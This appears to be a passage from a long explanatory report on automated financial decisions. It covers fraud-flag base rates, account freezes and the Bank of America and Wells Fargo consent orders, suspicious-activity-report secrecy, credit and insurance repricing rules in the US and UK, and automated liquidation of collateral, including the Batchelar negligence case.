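A flag marks an account, customer or transaction as suspicious. Monitoring software produces flags by scoring transactions or by applying fixed rules, such as flagging any cash deposit several times larger than usual. Banks handle flags differently, but Rosa's case could go through six steps.

| Step | What happens | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software marks her festival takings as suspicious | The system alone |
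| Alert queue | The flag joins a ranked list of cases | The system ranks them; an analyst closes or escalates each one |
| Hold | The bank delays access to the one deposit | Often the system alone |
| Freeze | The bank stops all payments from the account | The system alone at Rosa's bank; an investigator at some others |
| Suspicious activity report | The bank tells the authorities what it suspects | A compliance officer |
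| Closure | The bank ends the relationship | A manager or committee, sometimes under a fixed rule |

The steps don't always come in this order. At Rosa's bank the freeze takes effect before anyone has read the alert.

A suspicious activity report goes to the National Crime Agency (NCA) in the UK, or to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in the US. The officer who files it needs only suspicion, not proof. Failing to report can bring a penalty, while an unnecessary report usually has little consequence for the bank, so officers have good reason to report doubtful cases. If the bank also closes any account after three reports, a busy bakery could lose its account after three cautious reports, even though nobody had concluded that its owner did anything wrong.

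### Why most flags are false

Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,000 fraudulent accounts and 99,900 legitimate ones, so about 11 in every 12 flags are false positives.

If *b* is the share of accounts that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those that the model catches and *f* the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

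*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Because *b* is so small, better detection barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Catching every fraudulent account would raise it only to 9.1%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% instead would raise it to 15.3%, and the bank would have to cut that rate to about 0.09% before half its flags were correct. A manager choosing between two products should therefore ask about false alarms on the bank's own accounts before how much fraud each product catches.

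The bank also has to review the flags. If they arrive evenly over 250 working days, it gets 436 a day and, at 20 minutes a case, needs about 21 investigators to keep up. If it has 10, the backlog grows by more than 1,100 cases a week, and customers wait longer for reasons unrelated to anything they did.

If the bank freezes flagged accounts before asking customers about them, 99,900 legitimate customers lose access to their money for two weeks each, or about 1.4 million days in total. In a staged response, the bank first asks the customer to verify the transaction and delays only that payment. It limits the account if the answer is unsatisfactory, and freezes it only after an investigator has reviewed the case. The table is based on the assumption that verification and investigation each clear 90% of the legitimate customers and, wrongly, 10% of the fraudulent accounts that reach them.

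| Stage | What the customer loses | Legitimate customers affected | Fraudulent accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify and delay | One payment, for up to a day | 99,900 | 9,000 |
| Limit | New transfers, for up to three days; card spending and regular bills continue | 9,990 | 8,100 |
| Freeze | All access | 999 | 7,290 |

About 88% of the frozen accounts are now fraudulent, but 1,710 fraudulent accounts get through that an immediate freeze would have stopped. If each costs $2,000, the extra loss is $3.4 million, or about $35 for each of the 98,901 legitimate customers who avoid a full freeze. Staging is worthwhile if a full freeze harms an ordinary customer by at least $35 more than the milder measures do, which seems likely for anyone with rent to pay. If each case costs $20,000, the figure rises to about $346, and the bank has a better argument for freezing large transfers immediately.

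The 90% figures are invented, and verification would work less well against a thief who has also taken over the customer's phone. A bank can measure its own rates, but it is less likely to measure harm to customers, such as Rosa's late wages, because that harm, unlike fraud losses, doesn't appear in its accounts.

### The Bank of America filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards for 12 US states. In the summer of 2020, many more cardholders than usual reported unauthorized transactions. Criminals were targeting these benefits, so the bank had reason to worry that some reports were false. Until late September, staff investigating a report might compare the transaction's location with the cardholder's home, look at cash-machine footage or contact the cardholder.

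According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank, an automated filter then replaced these checks for any report that met one of three indicators. The bank rejected those reports and, for most of the period to March 2021, also froze the accounts. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of their benefits. In an internal presentation that September, the bank had acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of each account, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume.

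From 28 September 2020 to 8 June 2021, the bank relied on the filter alone to reject about 188,000 reports from more than 100,000 people. Freezes lasted weeks and in some cases months. Some cardholders missed bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. The bank also ran the filter over more than 11,000 Californian claims it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

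In California, the process for unfreezing an account was almost as harmful as the filter that froze it. The bank generally told people to verify their identity through the state's employment department, which in August 2020 had been answering and resolving 1% of its calls. It made an exception only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press. The bank had not warned the department about the freezes or mentioned them in its rejection letters, and some call-centre agents wrongly blamed the state. In March 2021 the bank switched to a block that cardholders could lift by verifying their identity with the bank, an option it could presumably have offered from the start.

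The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings. It had to stop rejecting reports or freezing these accounts based on a filter alone, consider all relevant information, and let Californian cardholders verify their identity at its branches. It also had to repay wrongly rejected claims, pay a lump sum for the harm caused by lost access, and let people with larger losses apply for more through an independent administrator.

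### The Wells Fargo freezes

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo describes a system that identified accounts with suspect deposits "for employee review" before the bank froze them. From at least 2011 to October 2016, the bank then typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts, even though only one deposit was in doubt. More than a million customers lost access to their funds, for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

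In its announcement, the CFPB blamed "a faulty automated filter" and said Wells Fargo could have acted without harming customers. The order focuses on the extent of the freezes. Employees may have deferred to the flags, but even a correct flag on a $400 cheque would not have justified blocking access to someone's salary if a hold on the cheque was enough to prevent further fraud. The order required the bank to hold only the deposit in question, or use another restriction short of a full freeze, whenever that was reasonable and sufficient.

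Wells Fargo also had to pay at least $150 to each affected customer or group of joint owners, and over $160 million in all. The $1.7 billion penalty also covered failures in car loans, mortgages and fees, so it is a poor measure of what the freezes cost the bank. The bank did not admit the findings either.

Both cases ended in substantial payments, but customers waited years for them, and the orders bound only the banks that signed them. Wells Fargo announced in January 2025 that its order had ended. The OCC terminated its order against Bank of America in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* describes a similar case, in which U.S. Bank agreed in 2023 to pay $5.7 million in redress and a $15 million penalty over account freezes and other measures on benefit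 cards. The CFPB also released U.S. Bank from its order early. Another bank could adopt a three-indicator filter without breaching any of these orders, but it would still risk violating the ban on unfair practices and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which requires a good-faith investigation when a customer reports an error such as an unauthorised transfer.

### What the law forbids a bank to tell

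American banks may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, or disclose information that would show that one exists. The rule is meant to avoid warning suspects and to protect the people who file reports, but many banks have treated it as a reason to tell customers almost nothing.

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators on 2 September, explains that the ban on disclosing a suspicious activity report does not stop a bank from discussing the facts behind it. A bank may discuss a transaction's dates, amounts and parties with the customer, ask where the money came from, and say that suspected fraud or other suspicious activity could be the reason for a restriction or closure. It may do so even if a well-informed customer could guess from those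 facts that the bank has filed a report.

The statement does not change the law or require banks to tell customers anything. *Regulators Clarify*, a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises banks to revisit their scripts and notices about restrictions and closures so that they use the discretion the law gives them.

In the UK, people in regulated businesses commit the offence of tipping off under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* if they disclose that someone has made a report and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* explains that the offence also covers disclosing that an investigation is under way or being considered. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, which helps explain why call-centre staff prefer to say nothing.

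Some explanations are clearly risky. The Gambling Commission, whose guidance applies the same law to casinos, warns that a casino cannot tell a customer at the time that a pending report is delaying a transaction. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2012) summarises *Shah v HSBC*, in which the High Court held that a bank that suspected money laundering could refuse a payment while it waited for official permission, and did not have to give the customer details of its report.

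In both countries, the law allows the bank to tell Rosa that it has restricted the account, which services still work, how to complain and when she will next hear from it. The bank can usually ask her for the festival contract and the till receipts, although a British bank must word the request so that it doesn't disclose a report or an investigation.

Firms also keep quiet because they fear teaching fraudsters how to avoid detection. That fear is reasonable about exact cutoffs. If a bank announced that it checked cash deposits above £5,000, launderers would bring in £4,900. But asking Rosa about her £7,400 deposit tells her only that this deposit attracted attention, which she could work out from the date of the freeze. A criminal with 50 accounts can learn the same thing by seeing which ones are frozen. A bank can therefore keep its cutoffs secret and still name the transaction, unless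 naming it would endanger an investigation.

### Notice before a closure or cancellation

Sometimes customers aren't told about a problem even when no secrecy law applies. On 22 May 2026, Pennsylvania's Attorney General announced an agreement with the car insurer GEICO about a new policyholder in West Philadelphia. The office's *AG Sunday and GEICO Agree on Improvements to Remedy Customer Confusion* (2026) reports that GEICO reviews new customers in their first 60 days, and that a tool with AI features selected her for further checks. GEICO asked her for documents and warned that it might cancel her policy. She thought she had sent what it wanted, and nobody told her otherwise. GEICO cancelled the policy, and she drove uninsured without knowing it.

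The tool only selected customers to check, and the harm came from an ordinary failure to tell her that her documents were inadequate. But the tool's selections determined who was exposed to that failure. The state was concerned that the process could confuse lower-income customers in particular. GEICO agreed to give selected customers an extra week, accept one proof of residence instead of two, train its staff to explain the process clearly, and follow the state insurance department's guidance on AI. The settlement is not an admission that GEICO broke the law.

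British bank customers have new protection against sudden account closures, but only if they signed up recently. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) explains that for open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, a provider must give 90 days' notice and a sufficiently detailed and specific explanation. Rosa opened her account years ago, so she would get the older minimum of two months' notice and have no right to reasons under these rules.

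The 90-day notice requirement also has exceptions, including one for when the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime, according to FIN.'s *Changes to payment services agreement termination rules agreed*. A money-laundering flag could therefore deprive customers of this notice when they need it most. A bank whose flags are right 8.3% of the time would probably need more than a flag to show reasonable grounds, which is another reason for a person to examine the case before the bank closes the account.

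American federal law sets no general notice period for closing a bank account and gives customers no general right to be told why. The duty to explain a credit denial doesn't extend to a frozen or closed deposit account. Recent federal action has focused on political and religious motives. According to the law firm Sidley, an executive order of August 2025 directed regulators to look for "politicized debanking". Final rules published in April and June 2026 bar three banking regulators from pushing banks to drop customers because of their views. These rules restrain the regulators, so they would not help a customer whose bank closed her account because of a false positive.

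### Time limits on a freeze

The bank can let any freeze imposed by software lapse after 24 hours unless a named investigator renews it and records a reason. A second person should have to approve any freeze that lasts more than five working days. A shortage of investigators would then end some freezes early instead of prolonging them, as it does now. Fraudsters could benefit from a backlog, but managers can prevent that by hiring more investigators or by raising the cutoff so that the system flags fewer people.

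When a British bank reports a suspicion and asks for permission to move the money, it must not move the funds for seven working days, or for a further 31 calendar days if the authorities refuse, as the High Court explained in *Squirrell Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc* (2005). *Frozen bank account no explanation*, a note by the law firm Brett Wilson, gives an example in which the freeze lasts up to 40 days and the bank cannot explain it during that time. Since 2017, courts have been able to extend the period. The Court of Appeal has held, according to the summary in *Money laundering*, that courts should not intervene in the initial periods, so suing the bank will rarely help Rosa pay this month's wages.

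The wording reproduced by Better Regulation allows a bank to tell a customer about an application for an extension without committing the tipping-off offence, subject to conditions. By then, Rosa might have been without her money for nearly six weeks.

The bank's own time limit cannot override this period, but it can reduce delays before a report is made and after the period ends. The bank should also send updates on a fixed schedule to every customer with a restricted account. If only customers who had been reported received a letter after seven working days, the letter would reveal the report.

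### Money for essentials

Suppose Rosa had £9,000 in her account before she deposited £7,400, and she owes £5,200 in wages. A full freeze blocks all £16,400. If the bank has no doubts about the older money, a hold on only the deposit leaves her £9,000, which is enough to pay the wages.

When the suspicion covers the whole account, the bank can still try to release small sums. Under the 2002 Act, *Part 7 Money Laundering* lets a British bank process transactions on an account without committing certain offences if the criminal property involved is worth less than a set threshold. For a larger payment, such as the wages, the bank can ask the NCA for permission. This will happen only if someone thinks to ask, so the investigator's screen should require an entry for what the customer needs to pay this week.

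### A reviewer who can see the file

Rosa cannot judge an explanation she is not allowed to hear, but the bank can appoint a reviewer who is allowed to read the whole file and question that explanation. Suppose the reviewer is Ines Duarte. She has authority to lift a freeze, and she reports to the board's risk committee rather than to managers whose targets depend on fraud losses. She reviews every freeze that has lasted ten days, even if the customer has not complained. At Bank of America, Californians' best hope was to get a complaint to an executive, which favoured people who knew a politician or a journalist.

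Duarte may be able to tell Rosa only that she has reviewed the case and that the restriction stays for now. For Rosa, this is weak accountability, but it is better than having the investigator judge his own decision, and a regulator can check Duarte's notes. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service can also accept evidence in confidence, so Rosa can have an outsider review reasons that she never sees.

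### Checking the alerts that staff have closed

Customers who aren't given reasons will contest fewer mistakes, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the system works well. The bank has to test random samples of its decisions, and American banks must largely design these tests themselves because regulators have rescinded their guidance on money-laundering models.

One sample should come from alerts that investigators closed as harmless. A second investigator reinvestigates 400 of them without seeing the first investigator's conclusion. If she finds fraud in eight, or 2%, the bank can estimate that it missed about 2,000 cases per 100,000 closed alerts. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 600 to 3,400.

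Another sample should come from cases that ended in a freeze. If 48 of 400 customers turn out to be legitimate, the error rate is 12%, which is about what the staged response above would produce. Duarte should look at who the 48 are. If most of them run market stalls and takeaways, the model has probably learned to treat cash businesses as suspicious, and the model owner should be told about this along with the bakery's case.

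The accounts that the model did not flag are the hardest to check. In the example, there are 9,891,100 of them and only 1,000 are fraudulent, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one fraudulent account. The bank can learn more by investigating accounts that scored just below the cutoff, where missed fraud should be more common, and by tracing frauds that victims or the police reported later. Neither method finds a launderer whom nobody has noticed. When a supplier claims that its model catches 90% of fraudulent accounts, the bank should therefore ask how the supplier counted the ones the model missed.

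## Controlling automated price and credit-limit changes

Rosa noticed the freeze on her account as soon as she tried to pay someone, but Daniel could easily have missed the increase in his interest rate. If he owes £1,800, an increase of two percentage points adds £3 a month. He might never have looked at the new terms if the garage had accepted his card.

Repricing attracts little scrutiny partly because Daniel hadn't applied for anything, so he had no refusal to contest. He can't see what the bank charges other customers, and £36 a year is hardly worth an afternoon on the phone. Inside the bank, managers approve a rule and then read averages for thousands of accounts. Nobody needs to open Daniel's file, though an underwriter might open Amira's.

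### How firms change terms

A card issuer's software typically recalculates each customer's score every month from payments, spending and new credit bureau data, then applies rules to set a limit and a rate based on the score. Issuers cut unused limits because people in financial trouble often borrow up to the limit before they default. Suppose the issuer puts Daniel's chance of default at 4% and expects to lose 80% of whatever he owes when he defaults. If he borrows up to his £6,000 limit, the expected loss is £192. Cutting the limit to £2,500 before he borrows more than that reduces the expected loss to at most £80.

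The cut itself can make Daniel look riskier. His £1,800 balance used to take up 30% of his limit, and now it takes up 72%. Other lenders' models may treat that as a sign of distress, and so may his own bank's model at the next review.

Insurers usually reprice policies once a year. One model estimates the cost of a customer's claims, and another may estimate how likely she is to renew at each possible price. Many policies renew automatically, so she has to act to avoid a price increase.

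Brokers change margin requirements, the percentage of an investment that a customer must fund with her own money. An investor who has borrowed $70,000 against $100,000 of shares has funded 30% herself, which meets a 25% requirement. If the broker's software responds to a volatile market by raising the requirement to 40%, she has to find another $10,000 or the broker can sell her shares. American brokers can generally do this without advance written notice. The software applies the change to everyone who holds those shares, and nobody considers her case even though the sum is large.

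### Pricing by cost and by willingness to pay

Two customers who cost a firm the same can still pay different prices. A firm that prices by expected cost adds a margin to what it expects to spend on the customer, including losses from default or claims. A firm that prices by willingness to pay also considers how likely she is to leave. If *c* is the cost of serving her, *p* the price and *s*(*p*) the chance that she stays at that price, the firm looks for the price that gives the highest value of

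*s*(*p*) × (*p* − *c*).

Suppose two drivers each cost an insurer £400 a year. The first compares prices every year. She has a 90% chance of renewing at £440 and a 30% chance at £500, so the insurer expects to make £36 from the lower price and £30 from the higher one. The second rarely compares prices. She has a 95% chance of renewing at £440 and a 90% chance at £500, so the insurer expects to make £38 or £90. The insurer expects to make the most by charging the second driver £60 more than the first for the same risk.

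Some customers pay less under personalised pricing than they would under a single price, so economists do not agree that it always leaves customers worse off. Rhodes and Zhou (2024) found that customers can be worse off when only some firms in a market personalise their prices than when all or none do.

Pricing based on expected costs is easy to confuse with pricing based on a customer's reluctance to switch. How long someone has held a policy may help predict both her claims and her reluctance to switch, and a model that uses it for both purposes combines the two effects in one price. To separate them, an analyst can recalculate every price with the chance of leaving set to the same value for everyone. Any remaining difference between two customers' prices comes from their expected costs.

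### A rate increase for 12,000 cardholders

Suppose a model raises the interest rate by two percentage points for 12,000 of a lender's 100,000 cardholders. Their average balance is $4,000, so they each pay an average of $80 more a year, and the lender gains $960,000 a year if they all stay and pay. One manager approved the model, another set a target for interest income, and a program changed the rates overnight, so no employee decided any individual case. The average rate across all 100,000 accounts rises by only 0.24 points, which would probably not alarm anyone reading a monthly report.

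An American lender would collect the $80 more slowly, as new purchases replaced old debt. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 generally requires 45 days' notice of a rate increase and bars the issuer from applying the new rate to existing balances, with exceptions, including one for customers more than 60 days behind.

A pricing committee (the managers who approve such changes) needs to know who is paying more and why. It also needs a comparison group, because some customers would have left or defaulted without the increase. Suppose the model in fact selected 14,000 people and the lender kept 2,000 of them, chosen at random, on their old rate, with 1,000 from each of the two groups in the table. The figures in brackets show what happened to these 2,000 over the following year.

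| | Higher predicted losses | Unlikely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose rate rose | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Main reason | Missed payments to other lenders | Stayed after earlier increases |
| Change in expected annual loss per customer | +$80 | None |
| Extra interest if all stay and pay | $560,000 | $400,000 |
| Closed their accounts | 9% (5%) | 3% (2%) |
| Defaulted | 5.5% (5.0%) | 3.2% (3.0%) |

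The $560,000 from the first group covers an increase in expected losses. The lender collects the $400,000 from the second group because these customers tend not to leave, not to cover any new cost. The committee should vote on the two increases separately, since an argument for one does not support the other.

The table also shows that the lender gains less than $960,000. The increase led to 330 more closures and 45 more defaults than occurred among customers on the old rate. If each closure costs the lender $230 (the $80 and $150 of other profit) and each default costs $4,080, the gain falls to about $700,000.

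Even that figure is uncertain, because with only 1,000 people in the first comparison group, chance could move the difference in default rates by about 1.5 percentage points either way. The true number of extra defaults in that group could be from none to about 137, and 137 would cost about $559,000, almost all the extra interest the group pays. The committee should therefore combine several rounds of increases, or hold back more people, before it concludes that the increases are harmless.

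Repeated increases can also go unnoticed in averages. Someone whose rate rose by two points in each of four reviews pays $320 more a year, although every report described a small change. The committee can set a limit, such as three points in any 12 months, beyond which a named employee has to approve the individual case. It should also read a dozen randomly chosen complete files each quarter and review results by customer group, as in a test for disparate impact.

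### When US law requires notice

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has counted "a change in the terms of an existing credit arrangement" as adverse action since 1976, so a lender must give the customer reasons, much as it would after a denial. Regulation B narrows this to unfavourable changes that do not affect all or substantially all of a class of the lender's accounts. In a class of 100,000 accounts, raising the rate on 12,000 would almost certainly count as adverse action, but raising it on all of them would not. The lender has 30 days to send the notice.

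The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, makes it difficult for a lender to argue that the 12,000 are a class of their own. In one of its examples, a lender closes accounts with limits under $400 and keeps those with higher limits, and the closures still count as adverse action.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a lender need not give reasons for a change that the customer expressly agreed to, or for action it takes in connection with "inactivity, default, or delinquency as to that account". It can therefore cut the limit on an inactive card without giving a reason. The second exception covers only the account in question, so the 7,000 cardholders who missed payments to other lenders should still get notices if they have paid this account on time.

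Lenders have disputed whether existing customers have these rights. The Act gives them to an "applicant", defined as someone who applies for credit or for its renewal or continuation, and an existing cardholder is not obviously applying for anything. The CFPB's *Revocations or Unfavorable Changes to the Terms of Existing Credit Arrangements* (2022), an advisory opinion, rejected this argument. It pointed out that only people who already have credit can have their existing terms changed, so the duty to explain such changes would make no sense if it protected only people with pending applications. In 1975, the Federal Reserve had also defined "applicant" to include existing borrowers, and Congress did not change that definition when it rewrote the Act a year later.

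This argument is strong, and the problem it addressed may have been large. Lenders cut limits on more than 10 million card accounts in 2020, and the CFPB said it knew of lenders that failed to send the required notices, though it did not say how many.

The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with the two circulars on reasons for denials. The duty remains here too, because Regulation B still defines an applicant as anyone who requests or "has received" credit. However, a customer who sues can no longer cite the opinion as the agency's current position.

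The risk-based pricing rules under the Fair Credit Reporting Act require another notice. Its main purpose, according to the FTC (2009), is to alert people to negative information in their credit reports so that they can correct mistakes. For new credit, a lender must notify customers who get materially worse terms than a substantial proportion of its other customers. The CFPB's *§ 1022.72 General requirements for risk-based pricing notices* lets the lender skip comparing individual terms if it notifies everyone who scores below a cutoff that about 40% of its customers exceed. About 60% of customers then get a notice, including some who may have received good terms, so people are probably less likely to read it.

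Under the account-review rule, a lender that raises an existing customer's annual percentage rate based on a credit report review must tell the customer that it did so. NAFCU's *Account Reviews* explains that the lender does not need to send this notice if it has already sent an adverse action notice. The rule covers only rate increases, so a customer whose limit falls has to rely on the adverse action rules.

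It also does not apply if the lender used only its own records, as it might for the 5,000 customers who seemed unlikely to leave. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still entitle them to the principal reason for the increase, and an accurate notice would have to say something like "low likelihood of closing the account". Few lenders would want to send that notice, so the committee should read a draft before approving the increase.

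### Renewal prices and fair value in the UK

British regulators have gone further and restricted some prices directly. In its 2020 study of home and motor insurance, the FCA found that many insurers offered new customers low prices and then raised those prices at each renewal, a practice called price walking. About six million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion that year if they had paid the average price for their risk.

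Since 1 January 2022, insurers have had to quote renewing home and motor customers no more than they would charge equivalent new customers who came through the same sales channel. The insurer in the earlier example could no longer charge the second driver £500 at renewal if it offered new customers with her risk £440. But it could charge everyone £460, which would help her at the expense of the driver who compares prices. An insurer can also still raise a premium because it expects more claims, as long as it charges new customers on the same basis.

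The FCA had predicted that the ban would save £4.2 billion over ten years. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found that the gap between new and longstanding customers had narrowed. The evidence of overall savings was clearer in motor insurance than in home insurance. The total effect is hard to measure because the cost of claims rose sharply soon after the ban began, which would have raised premiums even without the ban.

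No similar ban protects Daniel, although UK credit card rules let customers reject certain rate increases by closing the account and repaying the balance at the old rate. His other protection is the Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. It requires firms to ensure that the price retail customers pay is reasonable compared with the benefits they can expect. Firms may still charge different groups different prices, but they must consider whether each group gets fair value and be able to show the FCA the evidence.

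The Duty would make an increase based only on customer inertia harder to defend, since customers get nothing extra for it. But "reasonable" is open to interpretation, and £36 a year on a card that works well may count as reasonable. A customer cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself. Daniel can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but he would first have to find out why his rate went up.

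### The FTC's proposal on personalised pricing

The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, released on 19 August 2026, is the closest thing the US has to a general policy on pricing by willingness to pay. It covers prices based on personal data, including estimates of how much someone will pay or whether they will shop around. If customers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their data, the FTC wants the business to disclose that it does, on what basis, and which types of data it used. Describing a price as "specially selected" would not meet that disclosure standard.

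The proposal has limited relevance to financial products. It says that insurance and credit prices "necessarily turn on a consumer's individualized characteristics" so that they reflect risk, and all its examples come from other industries, such as hotels and food delivery. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) also distinguishes insurance and credit prices from those that worry the FTC. The FTC Act excludes banks from the power the proposal relies on, and another federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states.

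However, the text contains no express exemption for credit, and its reasoning covers only prices that reflect risk. Borrowers probably expect to pay more after missing payments, but they may not expect a finance company to charge them more for rarely comparing offers. If a nonbank lender told the 5,000 cardholders that their rates had risen because of risk, the FTC could argue that the lender had misled them about the basis of the price.

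The agency has not finalised the statement. National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing* reports that the comment period closed on 25 September with more than 3,700 comments. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries*, a law firm's note dated 23 November 2026, still calls it a proposal. The note also reports that in October the FTC ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to explain how they set prices. Even a final version would not bind anyone, and the agency would still have to prove that a business had broken an existing law.

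### Whether lenders should reprice for risk

The case for repricing is that somebody has to cover the added losses when borrowers become riskier. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cardholders each have an expected annual loss of $120, and the expected loss for each of the other 100 has risen to $480. If the lender can't charge the riskier group more, it has to collect an average of $156 per cardholder to cover its losses, so each safer customer pays $36 for other people's defaults. Some of the safer customers will leave for a cheaper card, which raises the average for those who stay. A lender that expects this may refuse doubtful applicants, whereas one that can adjust the price later can take the risk of accepting them.

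But a rate increase reaches people when they are least able to pay it. Someone who has just lost her job is more likely to default, and fewer lenders will take over her balance, so she can't easily leave. The extra interest may help cause the default that the model predicted. If the credit bureau's data are wrong, she pays the higher rate until she notices the error.

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from the CARD Act, which made it harder for issuers to raise rates in response to new information. In *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (2025), Scott Nelson found that prices fell for riskier customers and for those less sensitive to price, but rose for others. More than 30% of the safest subprime borrowers faced a new price higher than they were willing to pay for a card. Borrowers gained on average, partly because the Act in effect insured them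 against a rate increase if they became riskier. Nelson's results do not support a complete ban on repricing, because issuers could still set different rates for new customers and raise rates on new purchases.

A lender that raises rates because of higher risk should lower them when the risk falls. The CARD Act requires issuers to review most rate increases at least every six months and reduce them where appropriate. The pricing committee can check this with a simple count. If 2,000 of the 7,000 riskier cardholders have returned to their old level of risk, according to the lender's own model, but only 200 have their old rate back, the lender is still charging the other 1,800 for the higher risk.

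## Setting limits before collateral is sold automatically

Daniel's bank could restore his old interest rate and refund what he overpaid, but nobody can undo the sale of Kofi's tokens, because strangers already owned them by the morning, when he could first have complained. His tokens were sold in a liquidation, the forced sale of a borrower's collateral once its value falls below a set level relative to the debt. Someone reviewing a liquidation afterward can do little more than calculate the loss, so any accountability for the sale has to be for the settings chosen before it began.

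### How a broker sells

A broker may sell a customer's shares after raising her margin requirement or after the share price falls. Suppose a customer owes $70,000 on shares worth $100,000, and her own stake must be at least 25% of their value. If the shares fall to $90,000, her stake falls to $20,000, or 22%. The software then sells $10,000 of shares to repay part of the loan, which leaves her with $80,000 of shares, a $60,000 debt and a stake of exactly 25%.

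The annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) of Interactive Brokers, a US broker with about 4.4 million customers, describes a fully automated credit process. The software continuously recalculates each customer's collateral requirement, warns customers as they approach it, and sells their collateral if they fall short. Staff monitor the sales. If an exchange sends wrong prices, risk specialists can temporarily halt sales that meet specific criteria, but the company tightly restricts that power. The company says the system protects it and its customers from excessive losses and helps keep costs low.

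### How a lending protocol sells

A lending protocol does a similar job through published code on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Depositors supply tokens for others to borrow, and borrowers lock up other tokens as collateral. Many protocols measure the safety of a loan by its health factor:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt.

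The threshold is the largest share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach. Suppose a borrower locks up ten units worth $3,000 each, the threshold is 0.8, and she owes $20,000. Her health factor is

(10 × 3,000 × 0.8) / 20,000 = 1.2.

The code allows a sale once the factor drops below 1, which happens when the price falls below 20,000 / (10 × 0.8), or $2,500. Kofi's contract expressed the same setting as collateral worth 125% of the debt, which is equivalent to a debt worth 80% of the collateral.

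The code can't look up market prices by itself, so it relies on a price feed, a service that supplies outside prices to the blockchain. When the factor drops below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus, which is the borrower's penalty. Professional liquidators run programs that compete to collect the bonus first.

Now suppose the feed wrongly reports $2,400 while the market price is still $3,000. The factor becomes 0.96, so a sound loan can be liquidated. If a liquidator repays $10,000 of the debt and the penalty is 5%, the code gives him $10,500 of collateral, valued at the wrong price. At $2,400 each, that is 4.375 units, which are worth $13,125 at the market price. The borrower loses $3,125, of which only $500 is the penalty she agreed to.

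### Why nobody can review each sale

Priya Shah, the underwriter at Amira's bank, needs 20 minutes to review a refusal. In the liquidation that led to the main American lawsuit on this subject, the software finished all 51 trades in about the same time. A price drop also affects many borrowers at once. If 5,000 of them reach the liquidation threshold within an hour, spending 20 minutes on each case would take nearly 1,700 hours, and the collateral could lose more value during the wait.

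In a lending protocol, usually no one reviews a sale before it happens. The code lets any outsider start the sale, and Ethereum, the blockchain on which many protocols run, adds a new batch of transactions about every 12 seconds. People make all their decisions beforehand: the threshold for a sale, the penalty, the amount that one sale may take, the source of prices, the worst acceptable price, and who can pause the system. Each decision needs a recorded reason and an owner, just as a credit cutoff does.

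### Batchelar and the duty to design software carefully

On 24 August 2015, Interactive Brokers' software liquidated the positions of a customer, Robert Batchelar. He had sold securities short and would have to buy them back later, so a higher price was worse for him. According to FinanceFeeds' *Ex-customer accuses Interactive Brokers of inappropriate attempt to forum shop*, the software traded at prices from $5.00 to $83.40 a unit and made eight of the trades within 19 seconds. Batchelar claimed that it paid more than the market price and cost him between $95,145 and $113,807. The price range alone is weak evidence of overpayment, because the trades may have involved different securities.

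Batchelar sued the broker, its parent company and Thomas Frank, the executive responsible for the liquidation software. His contract claim failed because the customer agreement let the broker liquidate "in its sole discretion" and "in any manner". But in September 2018 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, revived his negligence claim in *Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers, LLC*. The court explained that under Connecticut law, someone who performs a contract carelessly can be liable even without breaking it. Batchelar's first complaint had alleged little more than a "programming error", but his revised one described how flaws in the software produced prices out of line with the market, which was enough to suggest negligence.

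The appeals court left open whether the defendants owed him a duty of care. In 2019 the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, held that they did, and that the duty covered both designing and using the software. In *Batchelar v. Interactive Brokers, LLC* (2020), the judge refused the broker's request to send the question to Connecticut's highest court. The 2019 ruling is therefore one federal judge's prediction of what Connecticut's courts would decide, and courts in other states need not follow it.

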